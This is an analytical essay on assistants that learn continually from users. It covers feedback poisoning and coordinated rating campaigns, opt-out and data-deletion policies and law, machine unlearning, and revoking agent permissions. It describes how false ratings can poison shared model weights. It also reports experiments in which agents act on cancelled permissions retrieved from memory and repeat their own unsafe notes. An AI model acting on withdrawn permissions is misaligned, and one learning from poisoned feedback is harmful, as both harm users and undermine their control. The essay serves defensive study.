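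Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a setting closer to the way language models learn. The system receives a user's preference between two answers, and the attacker can reverse that preference after seeing it. The regret is on the order of d√T + dC, where d is the number of features that describe an answer. The method gives less weight to feedback where the system's estimate is uncertain, because a single false label there could change the estimate a lot. This also reduces the weight of honest feedback on unusual subjects.

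The guarantees in this research assume a short list of options, or rewards that depend on known features in a simple way, so they don't cover the language models that motivate the work. An assistant that updates every night also lets attackers watch each new version and adjust. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that such attackers can be far more powerful than ones who poison a fixed dataset once, and develop a way to calculate bounds on the damage.

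Resisting manipulation also conflicts with following preferences that drift. A robust learner responds slowly to new evidence that contradicts old evidence, and a real change in preferences produces that kind of evidence. If an exponential average stands at 0.2, seven false acceptances in a row raise it to 0.62 when its learning rate a is 0.1, but only to 0.25 when a is 0.01. The higher rate also adapts sooner to a real change. A company could use the higher rate for each user's private profile, where a false rating affects only the account that gave it, and the lower rate for anything shared.

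### Checking the facts

Manipulation that gets past these defences may still show up in the model's answers. Before releasing a new version, the company can ask it factual questions that it was not trained on and compare its answers with known ones. The company can run this check alongside its other release tests, but whether it works depends on the questions. General-knowledge questions missed the poisoning in *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hillel and colleagues measured easily because they knew what to ask.

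A company doesn't know in advance what an attacker will target, but it knows what people have been rating. If praise for answers about one supplement suddenly triples, the company can ask the old and new versions of the model plain questions about that supplement, leaving out the attacker's wording. It should use both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, since the false financial news appeared in one form and not the other. The expense is in finding someone who knows the right answers. If nobody does, or if the ratings concern taste, the company has nothing to check the model's answers against.

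### Campaigns with a legitimate aim

Some people coordinate their feedback for good reasons. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with formalising the idea of algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate their actions to steer a learning system towards a shared goal. Related tactics include data strikes, in which people withhold their data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices.

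*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of fans who reorder their playlists so that a music service recommends an artist more often. One altered playlist has little effect, but many together can work. Simulations suggest that this hardly changes other listeners' recommendations.

Campaigns that depend on many users coordinating are fragile. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025) found that poor coordination could cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60%, and that a group twice as large with four times as much inconsistency could do worse than the smaller one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group that almost always succeeded alone had only about 25% success when a second group pursued its own aim. A lone attacker with 50 accounts has neither problem, so defences that only make coordination harder will tend to stop honest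 campaigns before they stop the attacker.

Suppose a migraine charity asks its members to mark down answers that leave out a serious side effect of a common drug. The company's software would detect hundreds of accounts giving the same rating on one subject within a week, the same pattern Viktor would produce. But identity checks can establish that the charity's members are real people with one account each, and factual checks can establish that their claim is true. The pattern of ratings shows neither, so a company that automatically deletes coordinated ratings will delete some corrections it needed. It would do better to keep such ratings out of training until a person has looked at the claim, and to give groups like the charity a way to submit their evidence openly.

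### Honest ratings that look unusual

Filters can misclassify feedback from a minority of users as an attack, even when those users aren't coordinating. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a method that estimates how reliable each rater is and prioritizes labels on which raters agree. The method performed well on language model benchmarks, but such benchmarks reward agreement with the majority.

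Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are blind and listen to its answers through a screen reader. They dislike answers with tables, but most other users like them. If half the answers contain tables, and blind users agree with the majority on 10% of those and 90% of the rest, their overall agreement is 50%. Randomly clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down would produce the same rate. A system that judges reliability by agreement with the majority would treat blind users' ratings as uninformative and ignore all of them, including the ones about factual errors.

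Bukharin and colleagues count "personal bias" among the causes of incorrect labels, and their correction terms would treat these users' objections to tables as outliers. Stricter detection makes such mistakes more common. The study of vote rigging on Chatbot Arena likewise found that tighter thresholds for suspicious behaviour interfered more with normal voters.

A company can reduce the damage by judging each user's reliability separately for each subject, so that a user's unusual view on tables doesn't discredit their report of a wrong dose. It can also check which users its filter excludes. The filter is faulty if, for example, blind users make up 5% of raters but 40% of those it excludes.

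The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping matters of taste out of the shared weights. If a user doesn't want tables, the system can save that preference in her own memory, where it takes effect immediately and doesn't require other users to agree. But claims about what cures migraines are true or false for everybody, and counting thumbs-up is a poor way to settle them.

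## When a user withdraws permission to learn from their data

If the company discovers Viktor's false ratings a month late, the ratings will already have changed the shared weights. Joel has done nothing wrong, but his opt-out creates the same technical problem because it withdraws permission to learn from conversations the company used for training months ago.

When a user withdraws permission, the company could stop training on what they say, delete its stored copies of their data, and remove the data's effect on the model. Stopping is easy because the company only has to leave the user's account out of the next update. To delete the data, it has to find every copy, including any in datasets already prepared for training. Even after deleting all of the user's conversations, the company may still be running a model that learned from them, and removing that effect means changing the model's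 weights.

### What four companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor all let individual users opt out of training and treat data deletion as a separate step. None promises to remove a user's influence from a trained model.

| Company | Future training after an opt-out | Stored data | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaves out new conversations | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days, with exceptions | No stated commitment |
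| Anthropic | Leaves out new and stored chats | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but may keep de-identified training data for up to five years | Stay as they are |
| Google | Leaves out future chats | Lets users delete chats, but keeps those that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | No stated commitment |
| Cursor | Leaves out customer data while Privacy Mode is on | Removes account data within 30 days of account deletion | No stated commitment |

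Anthropic makes the broadest promise about future training and states its limits most explicitly. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings*, turning off the model improvement setting keeps both new and previously stored chats out of later training runs. The data stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in runs that have already started. OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes a similar promise. With either of these companies, someone who wants earlier conversations left out should also delete them.

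Each opt-out has exceptions. If a Gemini user has turned the setting off but sends feedback, Google may use the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files. To improve its safety models, Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety software flags. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user's setting. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on customer data from the editor while Privacy Mode is on, but Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Grok Bot, which uses the same account, handles data separately.

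Some privacy measures make deletion harder. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, which protects her privacy. But deleting her activity doesn't remove those copies, because they no longer belong to any account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes a similar exception to deletion for chats that the company has already de-identified. To honour a later withdrawal, Joel's company would have to keep a protected record of which training examples came from him.

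A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that this duty ended on September 26, 2025, but that the company still held some data from April to September in October. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system and could use it only to meet legal obligations, so a company can keep a chat without learning from it.

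Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users switched training on. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, asked existing users to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training by October 8, after which they had to decide before they could continue using Claude. If users allowed training, Anthropic could use their new chats and any old ones they resumed, and would store them for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allowed training unless the user disabled it.

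Whether a company learns from users' data by default affects what it can infer from a user's setting. Under an opt-in system, a user who ignores the question has not given permission, whereas an opt-out system treats her silence as permission, although she may never have thought about it. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of developers' privacy policies, which found that six leading US companies fed users' inputs back into their models and that some offered no way to opt out.

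### Withdrawal and erasure in European law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who has consented to the use of their data can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If Joel consented to training in March and withdrew in November, the training in between was still lawful.

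But a company doesn't always need consent. The GDPR offers six legal bases for using personal data, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, relies on "legitimate interests" for training. This basis lets a company use data without asking first, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh its reasons. Google also relies on legitimate interests to train on Gemini chats, but it relies on consent for the Memory feature and for training on audio. noyb's *Your right to withdraw your consent (Article 7(3))* explains that someone can't withdraw consent they never gave, but can object instead. A company can reject an objection if it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, but it can't reject a withdrawal of consent. ChatGPT users can switch off training without giving reasons, so the difference has little practical effect on future training.

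A person can demand that a company erase their data after withdrawing consent if the company has no other legal basis for using it, or after objecting if the company has no overriding grounds to continue. They can also demand erasure if the company used the data unlawfully. Exceptions apply, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* warns users that their rights over training data are limited and that acting on requests can be complex.

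Whether a right to erasure applies to the model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, whether by attacking the weights or by querying the model.

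Suppose Joel once told the assistant his address, and a stranger can get the shared model to repeat it. Joel then has a strong argument that the company is still storing his address, even if it has deleted the conversation. If learning from Joel has only made the model slightly more likely to give short answers, it is hard to identify any personal data that remains. European data protection law may therefore require the company to deal with the address without requiring it to undo everything else the model learned from him.

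The opinion also considers models that a company trained unlawfully, as it would have done if it had ignored Joel's setting and trained on his chats. Fox Rothschild (2024) lists remedies ranging from a fine to deletion of the whole dataset or the model. A regulator must choose a proportionate measure and consider whether the company could retrain the model instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* notes that regulators might also order retraining. If the same company keeps using a model that still holds personal data, EDPB (2025) guidance says to assess case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. But if the company has truly anonymised the model, the breach should not affect its later use.

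Courts have since begun to rule on related questions. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in interim proceedings to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, accepting that legitimate interests could justify the training. Two copyright judgments in November 2025 differed on whether a model contains its training data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics in their weights, because simple prompts could make the models output them. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images. Neither copyright case concerned privacy, but the Munich court's reasoning would help someone whose address a model can reproduce.

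That month, the European Commission proposed a further change, the "Digital Omnibus", which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI but give people an unconditional right to object. This right would make objecting more like withdrawing consent, though it would not by itself specify what a company must do about models it had already trained.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

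The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their users. Its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is the closest to Joel's. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying this. It had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

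The order covered models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data (Mintz, 2024). The company had 90 days to destroy them, and a year later it confirmed that it had. In 2022, the US government brought a similar case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children run by WW International, and the FTC ordered the company to delete algorithms (Akin Gump, *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, 2022).

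These orders would be severe for a model that learns continually. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours would produce 432 more in 90 days, each developed partly with the same data unless the company had restarted from a version developed without it. But the orders punished deception and unlawful collection. A company that clearly tells users it won't change models it has already trained does not break a promise by leaving those models unchanged.

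The FTC has also become more cautious about restricting AI products. In December 2025, it cancelled a 2024 order that had banned the AI writing company Rytr from offering a tool for generating reviews, as reported in Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*. That order did not involve deleting a model, so the cancellation doesn't overturn the Everalbum approach, but it suggests that the commission may use severe remedies less readily.

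### Retraining only part of the system

The surest form of machine unlearning is to delete Joel's data and retrain the model from scratch. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Unlearning is therefore called exact if it is as likely to produce any given set of weights as retraining without his data would be.

Retraining a large model for each withdrawal would cost far too much. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) proposes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. A company divides its data into separate shards and trains one model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each new slice. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

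When Joel withdraws, the company takes the model trained on the shard with his data and retrains it without that data, starting from the last checkpoint before his data appeared. The other models were not trained on his data, so they stay as they are. This works only if all of Joel's conversations are in one shard. In the experiments, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

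Its advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, one withdrawal affects 5% of the models. If 50 people withdraw before the next update, the expected share is:

1 − (19/20)^50 ≈ 92%

The company could use more shards, but each model would then learn from less data and perform worse. With language models, running 20 of them for every answer also costs about 20 times as much as running one of the same size. A cheaper version would freeze a shared base model and train only a small adapter on each shard, but it could not remove anything the base model had learned.

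### Removing data without full retraining

Certified removal doesn't aim for an exact match. Instead, it limits how far the updated model can differ from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set S of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(updated model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely after the update than after retraining. A smaller ε lowers this limit, and at zero each outcome is as likely after the update as after retraining.

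Their method suits simple models whose training has a single best solution. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where that solution would be without Joel's data, then moves the weights there in one step. The estimate is slightly wrong, and the error could reveal something about him, so the developer adds random noise during the original training to hide it. Each removal adds error, and once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain. The guarantee can cover the last layer of a neural network if the layers below it were never trained on the user's data, but it can't cover a language model whose weights were all trained on that data.

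For language models, researchers mostly use approximate unlearning, which has no such guarantee. One common method runs training in reverse on the data to be removed, to make the model less likely to produce it. The developer usually trains on other data at the same time to protect the model's general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but somebody has to check whether it worked.

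*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods on language models with 7 billion parameters, trying to make the models forget news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods did fairly well at stopping the models from reciting the text or answering questions about it. But only one avoided severe privacy leakage, where outsiders can still tell whether the text was in the training data. The methods also often damaged the models' general abilities, and they worked poorly when there was a series of removal requests.

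Leakage can come from forgetting too much as well as too little. Suppose a model that had never seen Joel's message would give the words in it an average probability of 10%. If the trained model gives them 40%, it probably remembers the message. If unlearning lowers the average to 0.01%, the message stands out just as clearly, because the words in an ordinary new message would not get probabilities that low. A successful method has to bring the average to roughly 10%, and the company can't easily find that target without retraining.

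Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) stored each weight of unlearned models in only four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Models whose unlearning was designed to preserve general abilities retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

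### Limiting each person's influence in advance

Differential privacy limits how much anyone's data can affect the model in the first place. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

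Suppose training without Joel's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that guesses his address. With ε = 0.5, including his data can raise that chance to at most about 1.65%, plus δ, which developers set close to zero. This limit holds no matter how unusual his data is or what else an attacker knows.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual training method. At each step, the method calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the changes and mixes in enough random noise to hide any one of them. For a guarantee that covers Joel as a person, the developer has to limit the combined contribution of all his conversations. If the guarantee covers only single conversations at ε = 0.1 and he has had 200 of them, his overall limit is ε = 20, which allows a ratio of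 almost 500 million.

A differentially private model with δ = 0 already meets the definition of certified removal at the same ε, even if the company does nothing when Joel leaves. Joel might not accept this, because his data still has a small influence on the model. If he objects to improving a commercial product without pay, a limit on what others can learn about him does not address his objection. The protection also weakens when many people leave together. The combined influence of 100,000 people may be large even if each person's was negligible.

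Adding noise to protect privacy also makes models worse. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee, with ε of at most 2, applied to individual passages of 1,024 tokens rather than to everything one person had written. Private training on user feedback alone could reduce performance less, because the base model would already have its general abilities. But differential privacy limits the influence of rare contributions as strictly as that of malicious ones, so the model would also learn less from small groups such as blind users.

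### A month of checkpoints

Now suppose that the company updates its model as often as Cursor updates Composer, every five hours. Joel's conversations go into one update, and he withdraws permission 30 days later. By then the company has produced:

30 × 24 / 5 = 144 checkpoints

Each checkpoint started from the weights of the one before, so all 144 are affected by the user's data. After a year, there would be 1,752 affected checkpoints. Deleting the checkpoint that first used his conversations would not remove their effect from the current model. Returning to the version before that checkpoint would remove the effect, but would also discard a month of learning from everybody else.

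The company could rerun the month's training without Joel's data. If it did this in every cycle for somebody whose data was a month old, it would rerun 144 rounds for each new one. If it saved up the requests and reran the training once a month, it would roughly double its training costs, and some people would wait a month for their data's influence to be removed.

Waiting for quiet periods wouldn't help a large service. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) reports 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, or about 428 every five hours. Not all of these requests were about training, but if withdrawals arrived at that rate and affected shards at random, SISA with 20 shards would almost certainly have to retrain every shard in every cycle.

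Even a full replay without Joel's data would not remove all of its influence on other users' feedback. If his ratings made the assistant's answers shorter, other users spent the month reacting to shorter answers, and their reactions trained the later checkpoints. Nobody knows how they would have responded to the answers the assistant would have given without him. The replay would also be off-policy, because it would train the model on reactions to answers from a different version.

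Differential privacy handles this better. If Joel contributes to only one private update, with ε = 0.1, the same limit applies to all later checkpoints and covers any effect his data has through other people's reactions, because nothing the company does with a private checkpoint can weaken the guarantee unless it uses his data again. But if he contributes to all 144 updates, the limits add up to 14.4 in the simplest calculation. A more careful calculation gives about 7.8 with a δ of one in a million, which still allows a ratio of more than 2,000. An active user therefore loses this protection within weeks unless the company adds much more noise to each update or caps the number of updates that can include him.

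Approximate unlearning becomes less reliable when training continues. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that a little further training on loosely related text could bring back what a model had supposedly forgotten. For example, training a model on general facts about Harry Potter led it to recite passages from the books again. The researchers restored this knowledge deliberately, but an assistant that trains on new conversations every night might do so by accident. The company would have to repeat its tests after every update, and it would need to keep some of the deleted data to know what to test for.

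Withdrawals can also depend on the model's outputs. Joel might opt out because the assistant told another user something that sounded like him. Gupta, Jung and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that such withdrawals break the guarantees of methods such as SISA, which assume that people decide to leave without looking at the published models.

For example, a company might divide 100 people at random between two shards. Each shard's model is noticeably more confident about the people it trained on. If everyone in the first shard notices this, finds it unsettling and withdraws, that shard is left empty and the other still has about 50 people. Had the company retrained from scratch on those 50, it would have divided them at random again, and the chance of all of them landing in the second shard would have been about one in a quadrillion. SISA has removed the data of everyone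 who left, but the lopsided result still reveals something about who they were. Gupta and colleagues used this weakness in a practical attack on SISA with image datasets. Their remedy adds noise to what the company publishes, so that people's decisions to leave can reveal very little about the random division.

A company can also shorten its line of checkpoints by restarting every three months from a base model that never used customer data, and training only on conversations it still has permission to use. A withdrawal would then take full effect within three months, and the company could give users the date. The new model must not learn from answers the old one wrote, because those answers could carry over some of the influence of Joel's data. Holding new data for a week before training would let people withdraw it before any model learned from it, but it would make the training data less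 current, which Cursor's method is designed to avoid.

### Learning that the company can delete

The company can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the shared model frozen and storing what it learns from Joel in a separate memory or adapter for him, which it can simply delete.

This holds only if the storage stays separate. If the company averages the adapters to improve the shared model, or trains that model on conversations in which Joel's notes are visible, deleting his file no longer removes everything. The company also has to delete backups and any summaries its software generated from the notes. Deletion can take time even when the system works as intended. Google warns that after someone deletes an email or a photo from a connected app, Gemini's responses may not reflect the change for days.

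If the assistant stores what it learns from Joel only in his adapter, other users don't benefit. When he corrects a mistake about train times or shows the assistant a better way to explain compound interest, it will still make the mistake or give the worse explanation to everyone else. The company could ask him to share a single correction and, if he agrees, store it as a separate fact with a link to its source. He could withdraw it later without any change to the model's weights.

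Joel's request is simpler because he wants to keep his private notes. The company can move his preference for short answers into those notes, stop using his conversations for shared training, and tell him when it will replace the last model that learned from him.

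## When a user withdraws permission to act

Joel's withdrawal may require the company to change a model's weights. Hanne's looks easier because the company only has to stop the assistant from paying her bills, but an agent can hold the same permission in several places, and cancelling it in one may leave it active in another.

### How an agent comes to hold permissions

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT, and Meta launched Muse. These personal agents keep working after the user closes the app. Each has its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps and accounts the user connects.

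The simplest kind of permission is an explicit approval. Muse needs the user's approval before it sends an email or buys something, and according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs a new approval even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. ChatGPT also offers lasting approvals. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that may appear before an action, with options such as "Allow once" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". A user who chooses "Always allow" to finish one job may not remember months later that the permission still applies.

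When a user connects an account to ChatGPT, the company that runs the account holds a permission separate from ChatGPT's own settings. If Hanne changes ChatGPT's setting for her email from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", ChatGPT will ask her more often, but her email provider will still give it access. She has to disconnect the account to end that access. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, other connected accounts can stay active even after she does this, and anything that ChatGPT saved to memory remains.

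Signing in to a website can leave access open too. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and let the dots sign in to websites through password managers. The user approves the login once. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the browser's cookies. xAI tells users of Grok Bot that even deleting a bot leaves its browser sessions open on their shared cloud computer, so they have to sign out of each website and revoke connected apps separately.

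An agent can also treat an old instruction in its memory as permission. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory. Suppose Hanne told ChatGPT in March to pay the electricity bill as soon as it arrived, and it saved a note. She cancelled the arrangement in June, but a dot she creates in December could still start work with that note.

Ding and colleagues found less research on governing such records than on storing and retrieving them. They point out that, by default, nothing in an agent built on a language model prevents an expired permission from triggering an action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that leftover approvals also make attacks on agents more successful.

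### Memory systems that return cancelled rules

Software that manages an agent's memory often marks a cancelled fact as invalid instead of deleting it. This practice, called soft revocation, lets people check later what the agent believed at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the fact.

Researchers loaded five memory systems with an old rule and its replacement. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule forbade this. The researchers then asked each memory system an ordinary question about the subject, gave whatever it returned to a language model, and had the model choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

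No system enforced the cancellation in every case. When the change arrived as plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded it and stored both rules as if both were valid. Zep marked the old rule as cancelled in six of the nine scenarios but did not show the mark to the application, which therefore could not act on it. Graphiti showed the mark but still returned the old rule. When Shen and colleagues marked the old rule themselves, mem0 withheld it until they switched off a filter that is on by default.

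Graphiti, and mem0 without its filter, returned both rules and ranked the old one first in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the old rules tended to be worded more absolutely, which similarity search favours. The models received only the text of the two rules, with nothing to indicate which was current, and chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

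An explicit prohibition in the model's instructions seemed to help. The model chose the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials in scenarios with a prohibition, compared with 81.0% in scenarios without one. But the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways, and models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without a prohibition.

The comparison within mem0 is better evidence about the cause. With the same data and the filter switched off, 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model went from safe to unsafe, and none went from unsafe to safe. The scenarios concerned company policies, so the percentages don't carry over to household bills. But the mechanism could carry over if an agent's memory held both "pay Hanne's bills when they arrive" and "ask Hanne before paying anything".

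### Checking a record when the agent reads it

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on Graphiti and on mem0 with its filter off.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Blocking a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing records marked as revoked before the model reads them | 0% |

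Telling the model to disregard old facts helped little because it couldn't identify which facts were old. Blocking actions afterwards worked better, but the researchers had given the blocking software the text of the cancelled rules, which a real product might not have.

Removing the marked records worked every time, but only applies when the application can see the mark. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and checks each record as the agent reads it. The guard first withholds anything marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other about the same subject, and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the higher-ranked record as the newer one. On a memory system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current rule, and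 the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

Where marks were visible, the guard also reduced unsafe actions to zero. Its results varied by memory system when the change had arrived as plain text and might not have been marked. With mem0, the guard prevented every unsafe action, while the simple filter let through 5 of 810 with mem0's default settings and 24 with mem0's own filter off. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 45% to 39%. On cognee and Graphiti, it did slightly worse than no defence. Across all the plain-text tests, it wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records. Inferring a cancellation from the text is therefore less reliable than recording it properly.

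Filtering can also miss notes the agent has written. For example, an agent might pay a bill under a cancelled rule and then note that it pays this bill every month. This new note carries no mark. In 356 runs on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues stored an agent's unsafe decision as an ordinary record, and the next agent repeated it 72% of the time even though the filter had removed the old rule. When Graphiti processed such decisions in its usual way, it kept only 6% of them as current records, and the next agent acted unsafely 7.5% of the time. A company has to look for notes that the agent wrote because of the old permission in order to honour a cancellation fully.

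A second agent that reads the same memory as the first isn't an independent check. Shen and colleagues had a reviewing agent ask its own question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's task or proposal. The reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had chosen it.

### What an agent has to remember

Withdrawing permission is more complicated when agents pass permissions to each other. Suppose Hanne gives her assistant access to her bank account, and the assistant gives access to a bill-paying agent. If she cancels the assistant's access, the bill-paying agent should lose its access too, which is called cascading revocation. But if Hanne had also approved the bill-paying agent herself, it should keep its access. A list of who has access would be the same in both cases before she cancels anything.

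Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove how much such a list can leave out. Imagine a chain that begins with the user and continues through N agents, each of which received access from the one before. The user, or any agent in the chain, may also have given access directly to an agent further along. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants of this kind, and none of them changes who has access today. But each could determine who still has access after some series of cancellations, so the number of situations that a reliable memory must be able to tell apart is at least:

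2^(N(N − 1)/2)

With ten agents, there are 45 possible extra grants and about 35 trillion situations, all with the same list of who has access. Recording which situation applies takes only 45 yes-or-no answers, so the memory needs little storage, but it has to keep the right details. If users could add permissions but never withdraw them, ten answers would be enough, one for each agent.

A company could simplify the record by letting each agent receive a given permission from only one source. But then the bill-paying agent could not hold approval from both Hanne and the assistant, so it might lose access that Hanne meant it to keep.

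Better reasoning can't recover details missing from the memory. Suppose each of the 45 extra grants is equally likely to exist or not, and the memory retains half of the information about them. Choi and colleagues' bound then implies that any method relying on that memory will be wrong about whether a randomly chosen grant exists at least 11% of the time.

To test language models, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later cancellation but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both cases right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history. It solved none when given a summary of at most 256 tokens, but no model could have, because the summary was a fixed extract that was identical for both cases in a pair.

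In a further experiment, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, wrote their own notes. Each model received a series of events in eight batches and could carry up to 1,024 tokens of notes from one batch to the next. The events included direct and cascading cancellations, and permissions that expired. The model then learned of one more cancellation and had to decide whether an action was still allowed. For comparison, it also answered the same questions with either the full history or an exact ledger of who had granted what to whom.

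| Information available to the model | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

The models kept poor records even though the exact ledger would always have fitted into the space for notes. They also misread good records. In the tests with expiring permissions, Gemma's notes contained the information it needed for 30 of 32 pairs, as checked by a program that applied the rules to the notes, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The comparison between the ledger and the notes slightly favours the ledger, because the instructions described it as complete and warned that the notes might have gaps.

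These results suggest keeping the ledger outside the model and checking every action against it. Choi and colleagues tried this with a gate, separate software that checks each proposed action against a trusted ledger before carrying it out. Without the gate, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases, and all eight went ahead. With the gate, Qwen again proposed eight in 128 cases. The gate blocked them all, though it did not improve Qwen's judgement about what it was allowed to do. Eight is a small number, but the gate follows fixed rules, so its success depends on the ledger being correct and up to date rather than on the model.

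Shen and colleagues also tested a control at the moment of action, but it had almost no effect. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs with or without it. The control refused commands that looked dangerous, and most of the actions the cancelled rules allowed did not look dangerous. Hanne's electricity payment would also get through, because paying an electricity company does not look suspicious. The system would stop the payment only if it checked whether she still allows it.

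An agent can both filter its memory and gate its actions. The filter stops it from making plans that rely on a permission the user has withdrawn, and the gate blocks the action if the filter misses that permission.

### Lasting permissions and repeated prompts

Asking the user before every action looks like the safest policy. It is one of three modes that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes for the company's browser extension, Claude in Chrome. In a second mode, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks any it judges unsafe and asks the user when needed. In the third, it neither asks nor checks. The automatic review saves the user many prompts, but an action that is generally safe may still be one this user has forbidden.

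Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Suppose an agent asks Hanne for approval 40 times a day, and she would refuse one request in 400 if she thought about each one. She then gets a bad request about every ten days. After hundreds of harmless requests, she may develop approval fatigue, reading one prompt in ten and approving the rest out of habit, so that she stops only a tenth of the bad requests. If lasting permissions covered the 36 least risky requests each day and she read the other four, she would stop every bad request among those four.

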